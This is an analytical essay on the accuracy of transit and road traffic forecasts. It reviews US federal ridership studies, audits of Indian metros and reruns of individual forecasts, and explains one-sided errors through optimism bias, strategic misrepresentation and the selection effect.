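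They left out two German lines as statistical outliers because ridership on both was far above forecast. Including them reduces the average shortfall to 39.5%, which implies that the two lines averaged about twice their forecasts. The average without them better describes the typical railway, but a government that builds many railways will get some of the successes as well, so 39.5% is the fairer average. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 19% to 60% below forecast.

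The study found no sign that rail forecasts had improved in 30 years, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the average shortfall. The sample had 27 lines, about one a year, from countries as different as Denmark and Tunisia, and the researchers chose projects for which they could get good data. A moderate improvement could easily go unnoticed in this sample. A better test would follow one country's projects under one funding programme, and the United States has the records for that.

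### The four federal studies

In 1990, 2003, 2007 and 2020, the US government compared predicted with actual ridership on federally funded transit lines. The Federal Transit Administration presents the results together in its latest study.

| Study | Projects | Average share of forecast reached | Median share | Projects within 20% of forecast | Total ridership as share of total forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
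| 1990 | 10 | 42% | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| 2003 | 19 | 67% | 64% | 32% | 57% |
| 2007 | 18 | 72% | 64% | 33% | 59% |
| 2020 | 27 | 92% | 90% | 48% | 83% |

Judging by these figures, forecasters' errors fell from more than half to 8%. The agency attributes the improvement to experience, closer federal review, better surveys of riders and software that exposed faults in the models. It considers the 1990 results no longer representative.

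The 42% for the 1990 projects makes the forecasts look more accurate than they did in the original study, because it uses later ridership counts. When that study appeared, nine of the ten projects had less than half their forecast ridership. *The Predicted and Actual Impacts of New Starts Projects* (Lewis-Workman, White and colleagues, 2008), the report of the 2007 study, updated the counts for all ten, in several cases to 2006. By then most of the lines were well past their forecast years. Even so, Detroit's people mover, a small automated railway around the city centre, had 5,928 riders a day against a forecast of 67,700.

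Secondary accounts of the 1990 study sometimes present a shortfall as an overestimate. Voulgaris, for example, writes that forecasts exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average and by 85% at most. If the worst forecast had been only 85% too high, every project would have reached at least 54% of its forecast, which contradicts the federal results. The figures make sense as shortfalls, with ridership 65% below forecast on average and 85% below at most.

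Most of the early improvement came between the 1990 and 2003 studies. Lewis-Workman and colleagues found no significant difference between the 2003 and 2007 projects, and the medians in the table are the same. They also rejected, at the 95% level, the hypothesis that the 2007 forecasts were right on average. The apparent progress since then comes from the 2020 study, which measured accuracy differently.

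### Opening-year and horizon-year forecasts

The three older studies scored forecasts for a horizon year about 20 years ahead, while the 2020 study scored forecasts for the opening year, typically five to ten years ahead. The Federal Transit Administration acknowledges that opening-year forecasts are "inherently more accurate" and lists the switch among its reasons for the improvement. The switch could raise the score even if forecasting itself had not improved.

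The agency's table also gives a horizon-year forecast for 24 of the projects, so the effect of the switch can be checked. Dividing each line's actual ridership by that forecast gives an average of about 56%, which the agency does not report. Only three lines came within 20% of their horizon-year forecasts, and none exceeded them.

The difference between the sets of projects hardly affects the result. For the 23 projects with both kinds of forecast, the same ridership counts average 91% of the opening-year forecast and 55% of the horizon-year forecast. In total, the horizon-year forecasts for these projects were 49% higher than the opening-year forecasts, so sponsors expected ridership to grow by about half.

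The 56% is too harsh as a verdict on the horizon-year forecasts. Most of the counts come from about two years after opening, and the forecasts are for a later year, so the lines still had time to grow. The 2007 study allowed for this by extrapolating. If $A_c$ is the ridership counted in year $c$, the estimate for the horizon year $h$ is

$$A_h = A_c(1 + g)^{h-c}$$

where $g$ is the past yearly growth of the whole local transit system, limited to 3%. Salt Lake City's new light rail lines had 13,999 boardings a day, already 39% above the forecast of 10,050. Growth of 3% a year until 2020 turned this into 21,811, or 117% above forecast. That single extrapolation raised the average for all 18 projects by about four percentage points.

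Without extrapolation, ridership on the projects in the 2007 study averaged 59% of forecast. This is the closest available match for the 56%, and comparing the two shows no improvement. The share of projects within 20% of forecast is also almost unchanged without extrapolation, at two of 18 in the 2007 study and three of 24 in the 2020 study. GAO gives this share as 11% for the 2007 study, which matches the count before extrapolation, while the federal table gives 33%.

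Even this comparison is inexact, because the 2020 study does not list its forecast years. Those in the 2007 study were on average about eight years after 2007. If the lines in the 2020 study had longer left to grow, comparing their 56% of forecast ridership with the older lines' 72% is unfair to them. To reach 72%, their ridership would have had to rise by another 30%, which would take about 13 years at 2% a year.

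Growth on that scale was unlikely. According to Hoque, US bus ridership fell by almost 15% between 2012 and 2018, and rail ridership by 3% or 4%, even though the economy was growing and agencies were adding service. The pandemic followed. The fall in ridership also casts doubt on the 72%, because the 2007 study assumed that most of the transit systems would keep growing until 2010, 2015 or 2020, so the older projects' extrapolated scores were probably too high.

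The first ten lines provide a firmer basis for comparison. Each was the first modern rail line or people mover in its city or region, so planners had no local experience to draw on. Six of the 24 newer lines with horizon-year forecasts were also local firsts. Ridership on those six averaged 63% of the horizon-year forecasts soon after opening, while ridership on the original ten averaged 42% of forecasts after many years. Forecasts have very probably improved since that first generation, even on the less favourable measure.

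Opening-year forecasts may also have improved. On average, the railways studied by Flyvbjerg and colleagues carried 49% of the riders forecast for their first year, or about 60% with the German lines included. The 92% in the 2020 study is far better, but part of the difference arises because that study used later forecasts, made when the federal grant was signed. For 17 of the projects, the federal table also gives the opening-year forecast made when the project entered preliminary engineering. Ridership on those lines averaged 80% of the early forecasts and 87% of the later ones.

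An international sample from before 1999 is an imperfect benchmark for American lines opened after 2006. Still, the gap between 60% and 80% is large, and short-range forecasts probably improved. The evidence that 20-year forecasts have improved since the 2003 study is much weaker, and the government used the 20-year forecasts to rate the projects.

### Averages, totals and scatter

The 2020 study's average of 92% gives a small bus line in Flagstaff, Arizona, the same weight as the Washington region's metro extension towards Dulles Airport. The 83% for total ridership is also an average of the project ratios, but each ratio counts in proportion to the size of its forecast:

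$$\frac{\sum_i A_i}{\sum_i F_i} = \sum_i w_i \frac{A_i}{F_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{F_i}{\sum_j F_j}$$

The Dulles line was forecast to carry 69,600 riders a day but carried 32,100. It has 4% of the weight in the simple average and 17% in the weighted one, and it accounts for more than half of the total shortfall. Without it, total ridership would have been 90% of the forecast.

The average is more useful to a city deciding how far to trust its own forecast, and the total to a government paying for the whole programme. Between the 1990 and 2007 studies, the average rose from 42% to 72% of forecast, but the total rose only from 55% to 59%. Washington's original metro raised the 1990 total because it made up 44% of that study's forecast ridership and did better against its forecast than the other nine lines. In the later studies, large shortfalls held the total down. San Juan's Tren Urbano, for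 example, had 27,567 boardings a day against a forecast of 114,492.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also found larger errors on more expensive railways, but they had cost figures for only 17 railways, and the link appeared only when they used the logarithm of cost. Errors did not depend significantly on the number of passengers forecast.

Results in the 2020 study varied widely among projects. Houston's Southeast light rail line reached 33% of its opening-year forecast, and Norfolk's line in Virginia reached 159%. The mean absolute difference from forecast for the 27 projects, calculated from the federal table, is 27%, compared with 20% for roads with added capacity. Sixteen projects fell short of their forecasts and 11 exceeded them. Because the results vary so much and there are so few projects, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from roughly 79% to 104% of forecast, which is compatible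 with either no bias or an average shortfall of about a fifth.

Bus projects are too few to judge separately. The four with forecasts in the 2020 study averaged 99% of forecast ridership, ranging from 61% in Hartford, Connecticut, to 129% in Fort Collins, Colorado. Earlier bus projects did much worse. Counting growth to the forecast year, Pittsburgh's West Busway had 37% of its forecast riders and the South Boston line had 55%. These results give no reason to think that bus forecasts are generally better than rail forecasts.

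*Trust in forecasts?*, a study of US transit projects, found that forecasts for commuter rail were less accurate than for other types of line. Ridership on the five commuter lines in the 2020 federal study averaged 80% of forecast. *Trust in forecasts?* found no significant relationship between a forecast's error and the total time from forecast to count, but errors varied with how long the line took to build. This complicates the idea that forecasts get worse simply because they look further ahead, although the gap between the two forecasts for the same 23 lines remains.

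In seven of the 21 projects in the 2007 study, trains also ran less often at peak times than planners had expected. On the BART rail extension to San Francisco's airport, peak trains came every 15 minutes instead of every four, and the line had 38% of its forecast ridership. Lewis-Workman and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Infrequent trains may have put passengers off, or the operator may have run fewer trains because there were few passengers.

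### A larger American sample

The federal studies cover only projects in one grant programme. *Are public transit investments based on accurate forecasts?* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 164 large US transit projects, the biggest database of its kind. Ridership averaged 24.6% below forecast, and about 70% of the projects had fewer riders than predicted. The average shortfall was about 52% for forecasts made before 2000 and about 22% for those made since.

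This supports the view that forecasts have improved, but the recent shortfall is still much larger than the 8% in the federal study. When a project had several counts, Hoque, whose dissertation describes a database of the same size, used the one from the year closest to the forecast year. That is a better way to score long-range forecasts than extrapolating from an early count, but some of the counts may come from the years when transit ridership was falling.

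The database omits more than 40% of the roughly 283 large transit projects that opened in the United States between 1974 and 2019. One of the researchers, David Schmitt, assembled most of the data himself over several years, from sources that reported their forecasts in different ways. Many records lack important details, and projects with well-documented forecasts may differ from the rest.

The three averages are also hard to reconcile. If they are simple averages over the same projects, the overall figure of 24.6% implies that only about one forecast in eleven dates from before 2000. Yet Hoque reports that a little over 70% of the projects in the database were built since 2000, so the rest must have been forecast before then. Missing forecast dates may explain the discrepancy. The direction of the change is probably right, since it agrees with the federal results, but its size is less certain.

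Part of the recent shortfall probably comes from the unexpected fall in ridership after 2012. In Hoque's statistical model, ride-hailing services such as Uber reduced bus ridership by about 10% by 2018, and cheaper petrol reduced bus and rail ridership by another 3% to 4%. When Hoque adjusted the forecast comparison for such changes, average accuracy improved, but large errors on individual projects remained.

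The estimate for ride-hailing is uncertain because Hoque did not have trip numbers for each city. The model instead uses the number of years since the services arrived in each city, so the estimate could include the effect of some other gradual change. The model accounts for the fall in bus ridership much better than for the fall in rail ridership. Forecasters in 2005 could hardly have predicted ride-hailing, but their forecasts were still wrong. Officials who rely on a forecast are exposed to such surprises as well as to faults in the forecasting model.

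### Lines opened since 2016

GAO examined eight federally funded projects that opened between 2016 and 2021. Sponsors could give pre-pandemic ridership for four of them, though for only one of the two lines in Denver's project. Ridership was below forecast on all four, by about 30% on extensions in Seattle and Charlotte, 21% on Denver's airport line and about 4% on New York's Second Avenue Subway, although the New York figure was preliminary. The average shortfall of about 21% is closer to the 22% of Hoque and colleagues than to the 8% in the federal study, but four lines are too few to show which figure is more accurate.

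All eight sponsors told GAO that transit ridership fell steeply when the pandemic began. By the time of the review, only the sponsors of Fort Worth's line and Denver's airport line reported that ridership had recovered. Sponsors also expected remote work to keep ridership down. Analysts may not be able to separate the pandemic's effect from forecasting error for years, if ever.

The pandemic began just as forecasts made with STOPS, the government's own forecasting software, were becoming ready to check. STOPS came out in 2013, and at least 85% of current projects had used it. But of the eight projects, only San Diego's had used it, and that line opened in November 2021. The Federal Transit Administration had not yet compared any STOPS forecasts with actual ridership. The accuracy record therefore provides little evidence about the method that most American sponsors now use.

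Since 2013, sponsors have had to predict how many riders a new line would carry with current population and jobs, while forecasts for 10 or 20 years ahead are optional. This removes errors in projecting population and jobs, but makes the forecast harder to score. A line in a fast-growing city could beat its current-year forecast even if the model had overestimated how many residents would use it. A future federal study of these forecasts will again measure something different from earlier studies.

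GAO concluded that ridership predictions had improved less than cost predictions, and not consistently. In the 2020 study, 86% of projects came within 10% of their predicted cost, a stricter standard than the 20% margin used for ridership.

### Two Indian metros

Some recent shortfalls outside the United States are much larger. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit on Construction and Operation of Lucknow Metro Rail Project* (2025) reports that the plan for a metro line in Lucknow, a city in northern India, assumed 429,000 passengers a day in 2019–20. The line carried 54,000, a shortfall of 87%. The pandemic can explain very little of this, because the whole line had been running since March 2019 and the Indian financial year ended in March 2020.

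The first 42.3 kilometres of metro in Bengaluru, formerly Bangalore, opened in stages between 2011 and 2017. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Phase 1 and Phase 2 of Bangalore Metro Rail Project* (2026), by 2023 ridership had still not reached the level planners had projected for 2007. From financial year 2016–17 to 2022–23, fares brought in 17.6 billion rupees, 23% of the projected 77.4 billion.

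The revenue gap reflects more than forecasting error. Revenue depends on fares as well as passengers, the period includes the pandemic, and the revenue projection covers the metro's second phase, which was years behind schedule. The metro's failure to reach its projection for 2007 even 16 years later is stronger evidence of forecasting error, because the city had that time to grow and the network had begun to expand.

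The auditors also questioned the choice of a heavy metro. Indian planning guidance from 2011 recommended one only where peak traffic in 2021 would exceed 15,000 passengers an hour in the busier direction, along at least five kilometres. Below that, it recommended bus rapid transit. Bengaluru's first phase carried between 6,429 and 8,852 passengers an hour at peak in 2021. Since that was a pandemic year, the comparison is weak evidence that the original choice was wrong, and a count from 2019 would have been much more useful.

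The criticism of how planners used the forecasts applies regardless of the pandemic. They calculated the project's financial and economic returns from a single set of ridership figures, without testing how the returns would change if fewer people rode. Even after ridership fell short, the metro company converted all its first-phase trains from three cars to six, roughly doubling each train's capacity to 2,068 passengers.

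The auditors blame the low ridership on poor coordination with city buses, difficult access to stations and a lack of parking. These explanations are plausible, but the company had not studied the reasons in detail. Nobody had recalculated the forecast with the actual bus connections and station access, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the assumptions about them and how much from the model.

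## Reruns of single forecasts with the inputs corrected

Researchers have rerun old forecasts with corrected inputs, though nobody has rerun the Bengaluru forecast with the actual bus connections. They recover a forecast, replace one assumed input, such as the number of jobs, with its actual value, and recompute the traffic. Then they correct the next input, keeping the earlier corrections. Any error that disappears came from the corrected inputs, and the rest came from the model, from inputs that nobody checked or from a bad traffic count. The National Academies applied this method to six American road projects and attributed the remaining error to "unknown reasons".

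Ideally, researchers run the original travel model again. If they don't have it, they can use elasticities. An elasticity is roughly the percentage change in traffic that follows a 1% change in an input. If forecasters assumed a value $x_F$, the actual value was $x_A$ and the elasticity is $\varepsilon$, the corrected forecast is

$$F' = F \left(\frac{x_A}{x_F}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

In Lima, Ohio, forecasters assumed 48,312 jobs, but there were 38,801 when the road opened. With an elasticity of 0.3, correcting for this 20% shortfall lowers the traffic forecast by 6%.

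Elasticities are a crude substitute for a model. The National Academies took theirs mostly from research on total miles driven, not traffic on a single road. They found no elasticity for employment, so they used the one for income. The method also leaves out drivers who switch from one road to another.

Correcting the inputs can work well for forecasts of national totals, where drivers' choice of route hardly matters. The National Academies reproduce results from Andersson and colleagues (2017), who corrected several decades of Swedish traffic forecasts for population, fuel price, fuel economy, car ownership and national income. The figures imply that the corrections reduced the typical error in forecast growth from about 13 percentage points to 4, and that the fuel price correction accounted for most of the improvement. Forecasts for single roads have been harder to correct.

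### Six American road projects

The table shows the percent difference from forecast for five of the six projects, before and after correction. The sixth, a toll road in San Diego, had too few records for a calculation.

| Project | Original forecast | Corrected with elasticities | Corrected by rerunning the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastown Road, Ohio: widened part | −20 | −3 | −4 |
| Eastown Road, Ohio: extension | −43 | −28 | −32 |
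| Indian Street Bridge, Florida | −60 | −56 | −59 |
| Central Artery, Boston: rebuilt road | −4 | +3 | No model files |
| Central Artery, Boston: new tunnel | −16 | −10 | No model files |
| Cynthiana Bypass, Kentucky | −27 | Unusable | +8 |
| US-41, Wisconsin | −5 | −6 | No model files |

The National Academies conclude that correcting the inputs removed most of the error in four of these five projects. Their summary table supports this only for Cynthiana. The corrections also removed most of the error on the widened part of Eastown Road, which the table omits. But they removed less than half the error on the Eastown extension and in Boston's new tunnel, and made the US-41 forecast slightly worse.

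Eastown Road opened in 2009, during the recession. Jobs fell short of the forecast, fuel cost 29% more than the forecast implied, and off-peak traffic moved at 47 miles an hour instead of 54. Correcting these inputs explains nearly all the error on the widened part. For the extension, the National Academies give the shortfall that remains after correction as 25%, 28% and 39% in different places. The detailed calculation in their appendix gives 28% using elasticities and 32% using the model. The 39% comes from correcting employment alone, and no calculation in the appendix produces 25%.

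The extension's traffic count is also doubtful. It shows 44% less traffic south of one junction than north of it, a drop that the nearby homes and businesses can't explain.

On nearby roads that the project did not change, traffic was 5% below the original forecast, 10% above the forecast corrected with elasticities and 2% above the rerun forecast. The rerun was probably more accurate because the model could shift traffic to these roads when Eastown Road became slower.

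#### A bridge that correction hardly helped

The forecast for the Indian Street Bridge in Palm City was 42,900 vehicles a day, and the actual count was 17,129. Employment was 10% lower than assumed and population was 6% higher, so correcting for both changed the forecast little. Using elasticities to adjust for the corrected inputs improved the forecast slightly, and nearly all of that improvement came from fuel prices, which were 78% higher than expected.

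However, the forecasters had not assumed a fuel price. They had switched off the mode choice step, where fuel prices would normally enter the model. The National Academies therefore constructed an "assumed" price by adjusting the 1996 price for inflation. The fuel price part of the correction tests the effect of leaving fuel out of the model. The rerun corrected only population and employment, and it barely changed the forecast.

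The old bridge nearby carried about 48,000 vehicles a day in 2001. Forecasters expected the two bridges together to carry 95,700 a day in 2011, but they carried only 50,804 in 2014. The forecast therefore greatly overestimated total crossings, and a different split between the bridges could not have fixed that.

The National Academies suggest that retirees moving to the area travelled less than working families, and that the recession changed people's habits. They also suspect that the forecasters' method contributed to the gap, because it scales future traffic to existing counts and a new bridge has none. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested how much of the gap each would explain.

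#### Errors that had cancelled out

Boston's Central Artery project, known as the Big Dig, put an elevated motorway underground and added a tunnel to the airport. Its forecasts for 2010, made more than 20 years ahead, were very accurate for the rebuilt motorway. Employment was 21% lower than expected and population was 6% higher, while fuel cost 24% more than the evaluators' inflation-based estimate.

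Correcting these inputs reduced the error for the new tunnel but changed the error on the rebuilt road from −4% to +3%. The forecasts improved for nine of the 12 road segments and got worse for three. If the elasticities are right, the original forecast for the rebuilt road was close partly because an overestimate of jobs offset an underestimate elsewhere. The tunnel was the only part with a toll, which may explain some of its remaining shortfall, but nobody could test this without the model.

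The Cynthiana Bypass takes traffic around a small town in Kentucky. Correcting the employment and population inputs moved the average difference between forecast and actual traffic only from −27% to −25%. Correcting the input for traffic from outside the area moved it to +7%. The forecasters had assumed that this traffic would grow by 2.5% a year, which gave 9,031 trips a day passing through the area. An estimate based on later counts put the number at 5,123.

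With all three inputs corrected, the model forecast an average of 2,900 vehicles a day on the four segments. Actual traffic averaged 3,124, about 8% more, though the National Academies' summary table wrongly gives the difference as −8%. Traffic on three segments was within 4% of the corrected forecast. Traffic on the fourth was 50% above it, after being only 4% below the original forecast. The exaggerated growth of outside traffic had apparently hidden another fault in the model there.

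One possible fault is in trip distribution. The forecasters had no survey of trips within Cynthiana, so they gave every travel time the same weight. $F(t_{ij})$ is therefore always 1 in the gravity model, and distance has no effect on where people go. The rerun also changed how the model balanced trips from outside with destinations in town. Some of the improvement may come from that change rather than from the corrected growth rate.

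The elasticity results for Cynthiana are unusable. The printed elasticities fall by exactly 1.3 from one row to the next, from 1.2 to −7.9, which looks like a spreadsheet error. Applying them raises the forecast for one segment from 3,091 vehicles a day to 11,962. With the elasticities from the other projects, the corrected average would be about −21%, but that still omits the crucial correction for outside traffic.

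#### When an input responds to the traffic

San Diego's South Bay Expressway opened as a private toll road in November 2007, and its operator filed for bankruptcy in March 2010. The National Academies had neither the model nor comparable traffic counts, so they could only compare the forecast's assumptions with what happened later. Tolls were higher and household growth was slower than assumed, and in 2010 the number of cars crossing the nearby Mexican border was 32% below forecast. Crossings later rose to more than 20% above forecast.

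Tolls complicate any correction, because the operator raised them after traffic fell short of the forecast. The higher tolls probably reduced traffic further, but they were partly a result of the original forecasting error. Treating them only as a wrong input would overstate how much of the shortfall they caused. A 2003 federal risk analysis had put the chance of meeting the early-year forecasts at less than 5%, before anyone knew about the recession.

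### Tracing the error on two rail lines

Researchers can also compare the output of each step of a model with what happened. *Post-Project Evaluation of the Demand Forecast for a New Transit System* (Morikawa, Nagamatsu and Sanko, 2004) did this for the Tokadai Peachliner in Japan. The responsible authority had used a four-step model to forecast 31,000 passengers a day for 1991, about 15 times the actual number.

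Trip generation overestimated the number of trips by a factor of 1.7, and mode choice multiplied that error by about seven. Together, these two steps account for an overestimate of about 12 times, and the other steps and rounding account for the remaining factor of roughly 1.3. Most of the error therefore came from mode choice, the step that predicts how people will travel. Even with a perfect estimate of total trips, the forecast would have been almost nine times too high.

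Morikawa and colleagues got closer to the actual ridership with a model of individual travellers' choices that properly accounted for a competing railway and socio-economic factors. This suggests that a better forecast was possible, but they already knew the result when they built their model.

Forecast errors are much harder to diagnose without a working model. One example is the Hoekse Lijn, a railway west of Rotterdam that became part of the city's metro. In *Improving transport demand forecasting*, Onck (2025) compared a 2015 forecast for the line in 2025 with smart-card data from 2020 to 2025, but could not feasibly rerun the original model.

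Onck first lowered the forecast by 12% to allow for the pandemic's lasting effect on public transport. Total boardings on an average weekday were still about 25% below the lowered forecast. Without that adjustment, the shortfall would have been about 34%. The "actual" figures for 2025 are 2024 figures plus 3% assumed growth.

In the detailed comparison, boardings were 9% to 40% below forecast at seven of the nine stations, but more than twice the forecast at the beach station. The model left out beach trips because they depend on the weather, so the forecasters had estimated them separately. On the hottest weekday in 2024, the beach station had about 10,000 boardings, roughly 27 times as many as on a normal weekday.

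Long trips to the beach also help explain why total passenger-kilometres were 18% above forecast even though boardings were below it. The distance figure is less certain than the boarding count because the card data did not include where passengers got off, so Onck used a secondary model to estimate that and the direction of travel.

The thesis attributes about 60% of the remaining shortfall in boardings to known causes:

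| Cause | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Metro and bus services that did not run as assumed | 30% |
| Outdated assumptions about travel costs and the value of time | 20% |
| Competition from electric bicycles | 10% |
| Population and employment forecasts | 5% |
| Stronger beach travel than forecast | −7% |

The services that never ran are a convincing cause, because the forecast included an extra peak-hour metro line and a denser network of feeder buses, and their absence would have put off some passengers. But the percentages are judgements from comparing assumptions with later data, not results from a corrected model. The remaining 40% could include effects that reinforce each other, a slow build-up of ridership or faults in the data. Onck did the research with Goudappel, the consultancy that had made the forecast. This gave the project access to expertise, but it also makes an independent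 rerun desirable.

### Causes of the large misses in US transit

The Federal Transit Administration has compiled the causes of error for 14 transit projects whose ridership differed from the grant-agreement forecast by more than 20%. It used studies that project sponsors prepared after the projects opened. The studies listed 32 causes in total, an average of more than two per project.

Demographic assumptions came up most often, for seven projects. The properties of the model came up five times, as did the difficulty of forecasting for a city's first line of its kind. Three projects performed differently than planned, and three lacked the bus changes that planners had expected. Poor quality control came up twice, and only one project's study cited a slow build-up of ridership.

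The table of causes counts 11 projects below forecast and three above. The agency's ridership figures show ten below and four above (Phoenix, Norfolk, Fort Collins and the Central Corridor in Minneapolis–St Paul). Both total 14, so one project is probably in the wrong column. This hardly affects the list of common causes, but it makes comparisons between the causes of shortfalls and excesses unreliable.

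How often the federal list mentions a cause does not show how much that cause mattered, because a demographic error that shifted ridership by 2% counts the same as a model error that doubled the forecast. On the roads where the National Academies calculated the effects, correcting the population figures usually changed the forecast by only a few percent. The federal list therefore does not show that better population forecasts would remove half of the large misses.

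Even a successful rerun cannot show why forecasters chose an assumption. The Cynthiana rerun shows that 2.5% annual growth was too high, but the forecasters might have copied an old trend, made an honest guess or preferred a number that favoured the bypass. The National Academies describe all six forecasts they examined as showing "optimism bias", but their calculations establish only that the forecasts were too high. Evidence about motives has to come from other sources, such as interviews and court records.

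### Lost models and missing records

The National Academies had surprising difficulty finding projects for their reruns. They wanted fairly large projects that had already opened and had detailed forecasting records. Even the best archives had fewer records of forecasts more than about ten years old, and many projects with newer forecasts had not opened yet. Staff who knew about the older forecasts had often left.

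Kentucky's highway authority had not archived the documentation for the Cynthiana forecast. The researchers got it from a consultant who had kept a paper copy in her personal files long after leaving the firm that did the work. Boston's Big Dig left many records about construction, management and finance, but very little about how forecasters had handled uncertainty.

Old software was less of an obstacle. Some colleagues doubted that archived models would still be usable, but the researchers reran all three they received, including some at least 15 years old. They had to rebuild the Cynthiana model in a different program, but the rebuilt model's traffic volumes differed from the original's by only about 3%.

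The other three of the six projects had no model files available, even though the researchers had sought out well-documented cases. The share of forecasts that nobody can rerun is probably higher among ordinary road projects. The US has better arrangements for large federally funded transit lines. Since 2001, sponsors with full funding agreements have had to compare forecasts with results about two years after opening, and federal law has required this since 2005.

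For road forecasts, the National Academies recommend keeping the model files with the forecast, its documentation and its assumptions. A final report may list the population and employment totals, which are enough to correct the forecast with elasticities. It would rarely contain the zones, road network and settings that researchers need in order to tell whether the model itself caused the error.

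## Theories of one-sided error: optimism, deception and selection

Rerunning a forecast can't show why forecasters assumed too much, but researchers offer three main explanations for why forecasts are mostly too high. Forecasters may sincerely expect too much (optimism bias), sponsors may deliberately distort forecasts to win approval (strategic misrepresentation), or governments may tend to build the projects whose forecasts happened to be too high (the selection effect). Free roads need a separate, technical explanation, because many carried more traffic than forecast.

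### Optimism bias

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate the time and cost of a task, even when they know that most similar tasks ran late or over budget. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a set of experiments in which psychology students gave estimates they considered realistic of how long their theses would take. The students needed 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted.

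The usual explanation for optimistic forecasts is that people take an "inside view". They study the plan in front of them and imagine how it will unfold, instead of asking how similar plans turned out. The first number they see also influences them. In one experiment, estate agents valued a house after reading booklets that differed only in the listing price, which researchers had moved by up to 11% either way. Agents who saw a higher listing price gave higher valuations, but they denied that the price had influenced them, even after hearing the result. A ridership figure in an early plan could influence later forecasters in the same way.

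*Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg 2013, first published in 2009) retells a story that suggests experience may not prevent optimistic estimates. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members, including an expert on such projects, expected to need between 18 and 30 months. When a colleague asked about similar teams, the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The expert had not used this knowledge in making the first estimate. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

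Travel forecasters often lack even that kind of experience, because the traffic count comes years after the forecast and may never reach them. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, adds that optimists are presumably more likely to become project managers and lobbyists. Still, most of the experiments involved simple tasks and people who were not professional forecasters, so they provide little evidence of how large the bias would be in a ridership forecast.

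### Strategic misrepresentation

A principal-agent problem, in economics, arises when one party relies on another that has its own interests and usually knows more. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a chain of such relationships behind a local project that a state government pays for. Taxpayers rely on state politicians, who want to be re-elected. The state relies on the local government for information about the project, but the local government wants the money. The local government relies on consultants, who want to be hired again.

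Suppose a new line is worth $500 million to a city, which would pay only $100 million of the cost. If a higher forecast raises the chance of a grant from 20% to 40%, exaggerating is worth $80 million to the city on average. Any embarrassment comes after the line opens, often after the next election. Flyvbjerg and colleagues, in their study of 210 projects, suggest that rail promoters may have learned from "strong incentives and weak disincentives" that exaggeration benefits them. Competition strengthens the incentive, since a sponsor with an honest forecast may lose to one with an inflated one.

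Flyvbjerg calls the result "survival of the un-fittest". Governments fund the projects that look best on paper. Other things being equal, these are the projects with the most exaggerated benefits, so they later have the largest shortfalls.

### The selection effect

Choosing projects that look best on paper leads to disappointment even if nobody exaggerates. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove this for a very general model. Each candidate project has a true payoff $X$ and a forecast payoff $Y$. Across all candidates the forecasts are right on average, and a higher forecast makes a project more likely to go ahead. The average error among the projects that go ahead is then always positive:

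$$E(Y - X \mid \text{built}) > 0$$

A project whose forecast is too high by chance is more likely to be chosen. Projects whose forecasts are too low tend not to get built, so nobody finds out how much traffic or ridership they would have had. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize's value the most.

A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the true demand for possible new lines is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Each forecast equals true demand plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. The government builds every line with a forecast above 120.

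The forecasts average 100, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2 + 20^2} \approx 28.3$. The threshold is therefore 0.707 standard deviations above the mean, and about 24% of the lines pass it. Their average forecast is

$$E(Y \mid Y > 120) = 100 + 28.3 \times \frac{\phi(0.707)}{1 - \Phi(0.707)} \approx 136.7$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ the area to the left of a point under it. Half the variance of the forecasts comes from real differences in demand and half from error. On average, then, only half of a forecast's excess over 100 is real:

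$$E(X \mid Y > 120) = 100 + \tfrac{1}{2}(136.7 - 100) \approx 118.3$$

| Lines | Share of candidates | Average forecast | Average true demand | Difference from forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built | 24% | 136.7 | 118.3 | −13% |
| Rejected | 76% | 88.4 | 94.2 | +7% |
| All | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0% |

Ridership on the lines that the government builds falls 13% short of forecast, even though the forecasts as a whole are unbiased. About 88% of these lines carry fewer passengers than forecast, close to the nine in ten among Flyvbjerg's railways. A one-sided record therefore does not by itself show that anyone exaggerated.

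If the government raises its threshold to 140, average demand on the lines it builds rises to 126, but the shortfall grows to 17%. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove the general result that a stricter threshold selects better projects but produces larger shortfalls. Even at the original threshold, the selected projects have average true demand of 118, compared with 100 for all candidates. The worst projects would win only if their sponsors exaggerated so much more than the sponsors of good projects that the ranking reversed.

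Eliasson and Fosgerau tested whether the effect could be large in practice, using 461 road and rail projects that were candidates for Sweden's 2010–2021 investment plan. They treated the official benefits and costs as the true values, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects that then had the highest ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% made the chosen projects' benefits look about 15% too high, and a standard deviation of 50% made them look about 30% too high. The true benefits were therefore roughly 13% and 23% below the forecasts.

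The size of the errors was an assumption, so the simulation shows how much disappointment selection could cause, not how much it did cause in Sweden. It may understate the effect, because the official figures already contain errors and the projects' true benefits therefore probably vary less than the simulation assumes. Selection causes more disappointment when the candidates' true benefits are similar.

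The theory also requires forecasts to influence decisions, and the evidence on this is mixed. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite a 2010 Norwegian study by James Odeck as evidence that costs and benefits affect which projects governments choose. But *Do Planners Get it Right?* (Welde and Odeck, 2011), which Odeck co-wrote, cites the same study as evidence that the benefit-cost ratio did not significantly affect how projects were ranked. Forecasts may matter more at an earlier stage. A traffic forecast for a large project can cost several hundred thousand euros, so sponsors are unlikely to order one unless a rough estimate already looks promising.

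### Traffic that a new road creates

None of these mechanisms explains why traffic on free roads often exceeded the forecast. A likely reason is induced traffic, the extra driving people do because a road has become faster. They make more trips, choose destinations further away or drive instead of taking the bus. Over the years, homes and workplaces may also move further apart.

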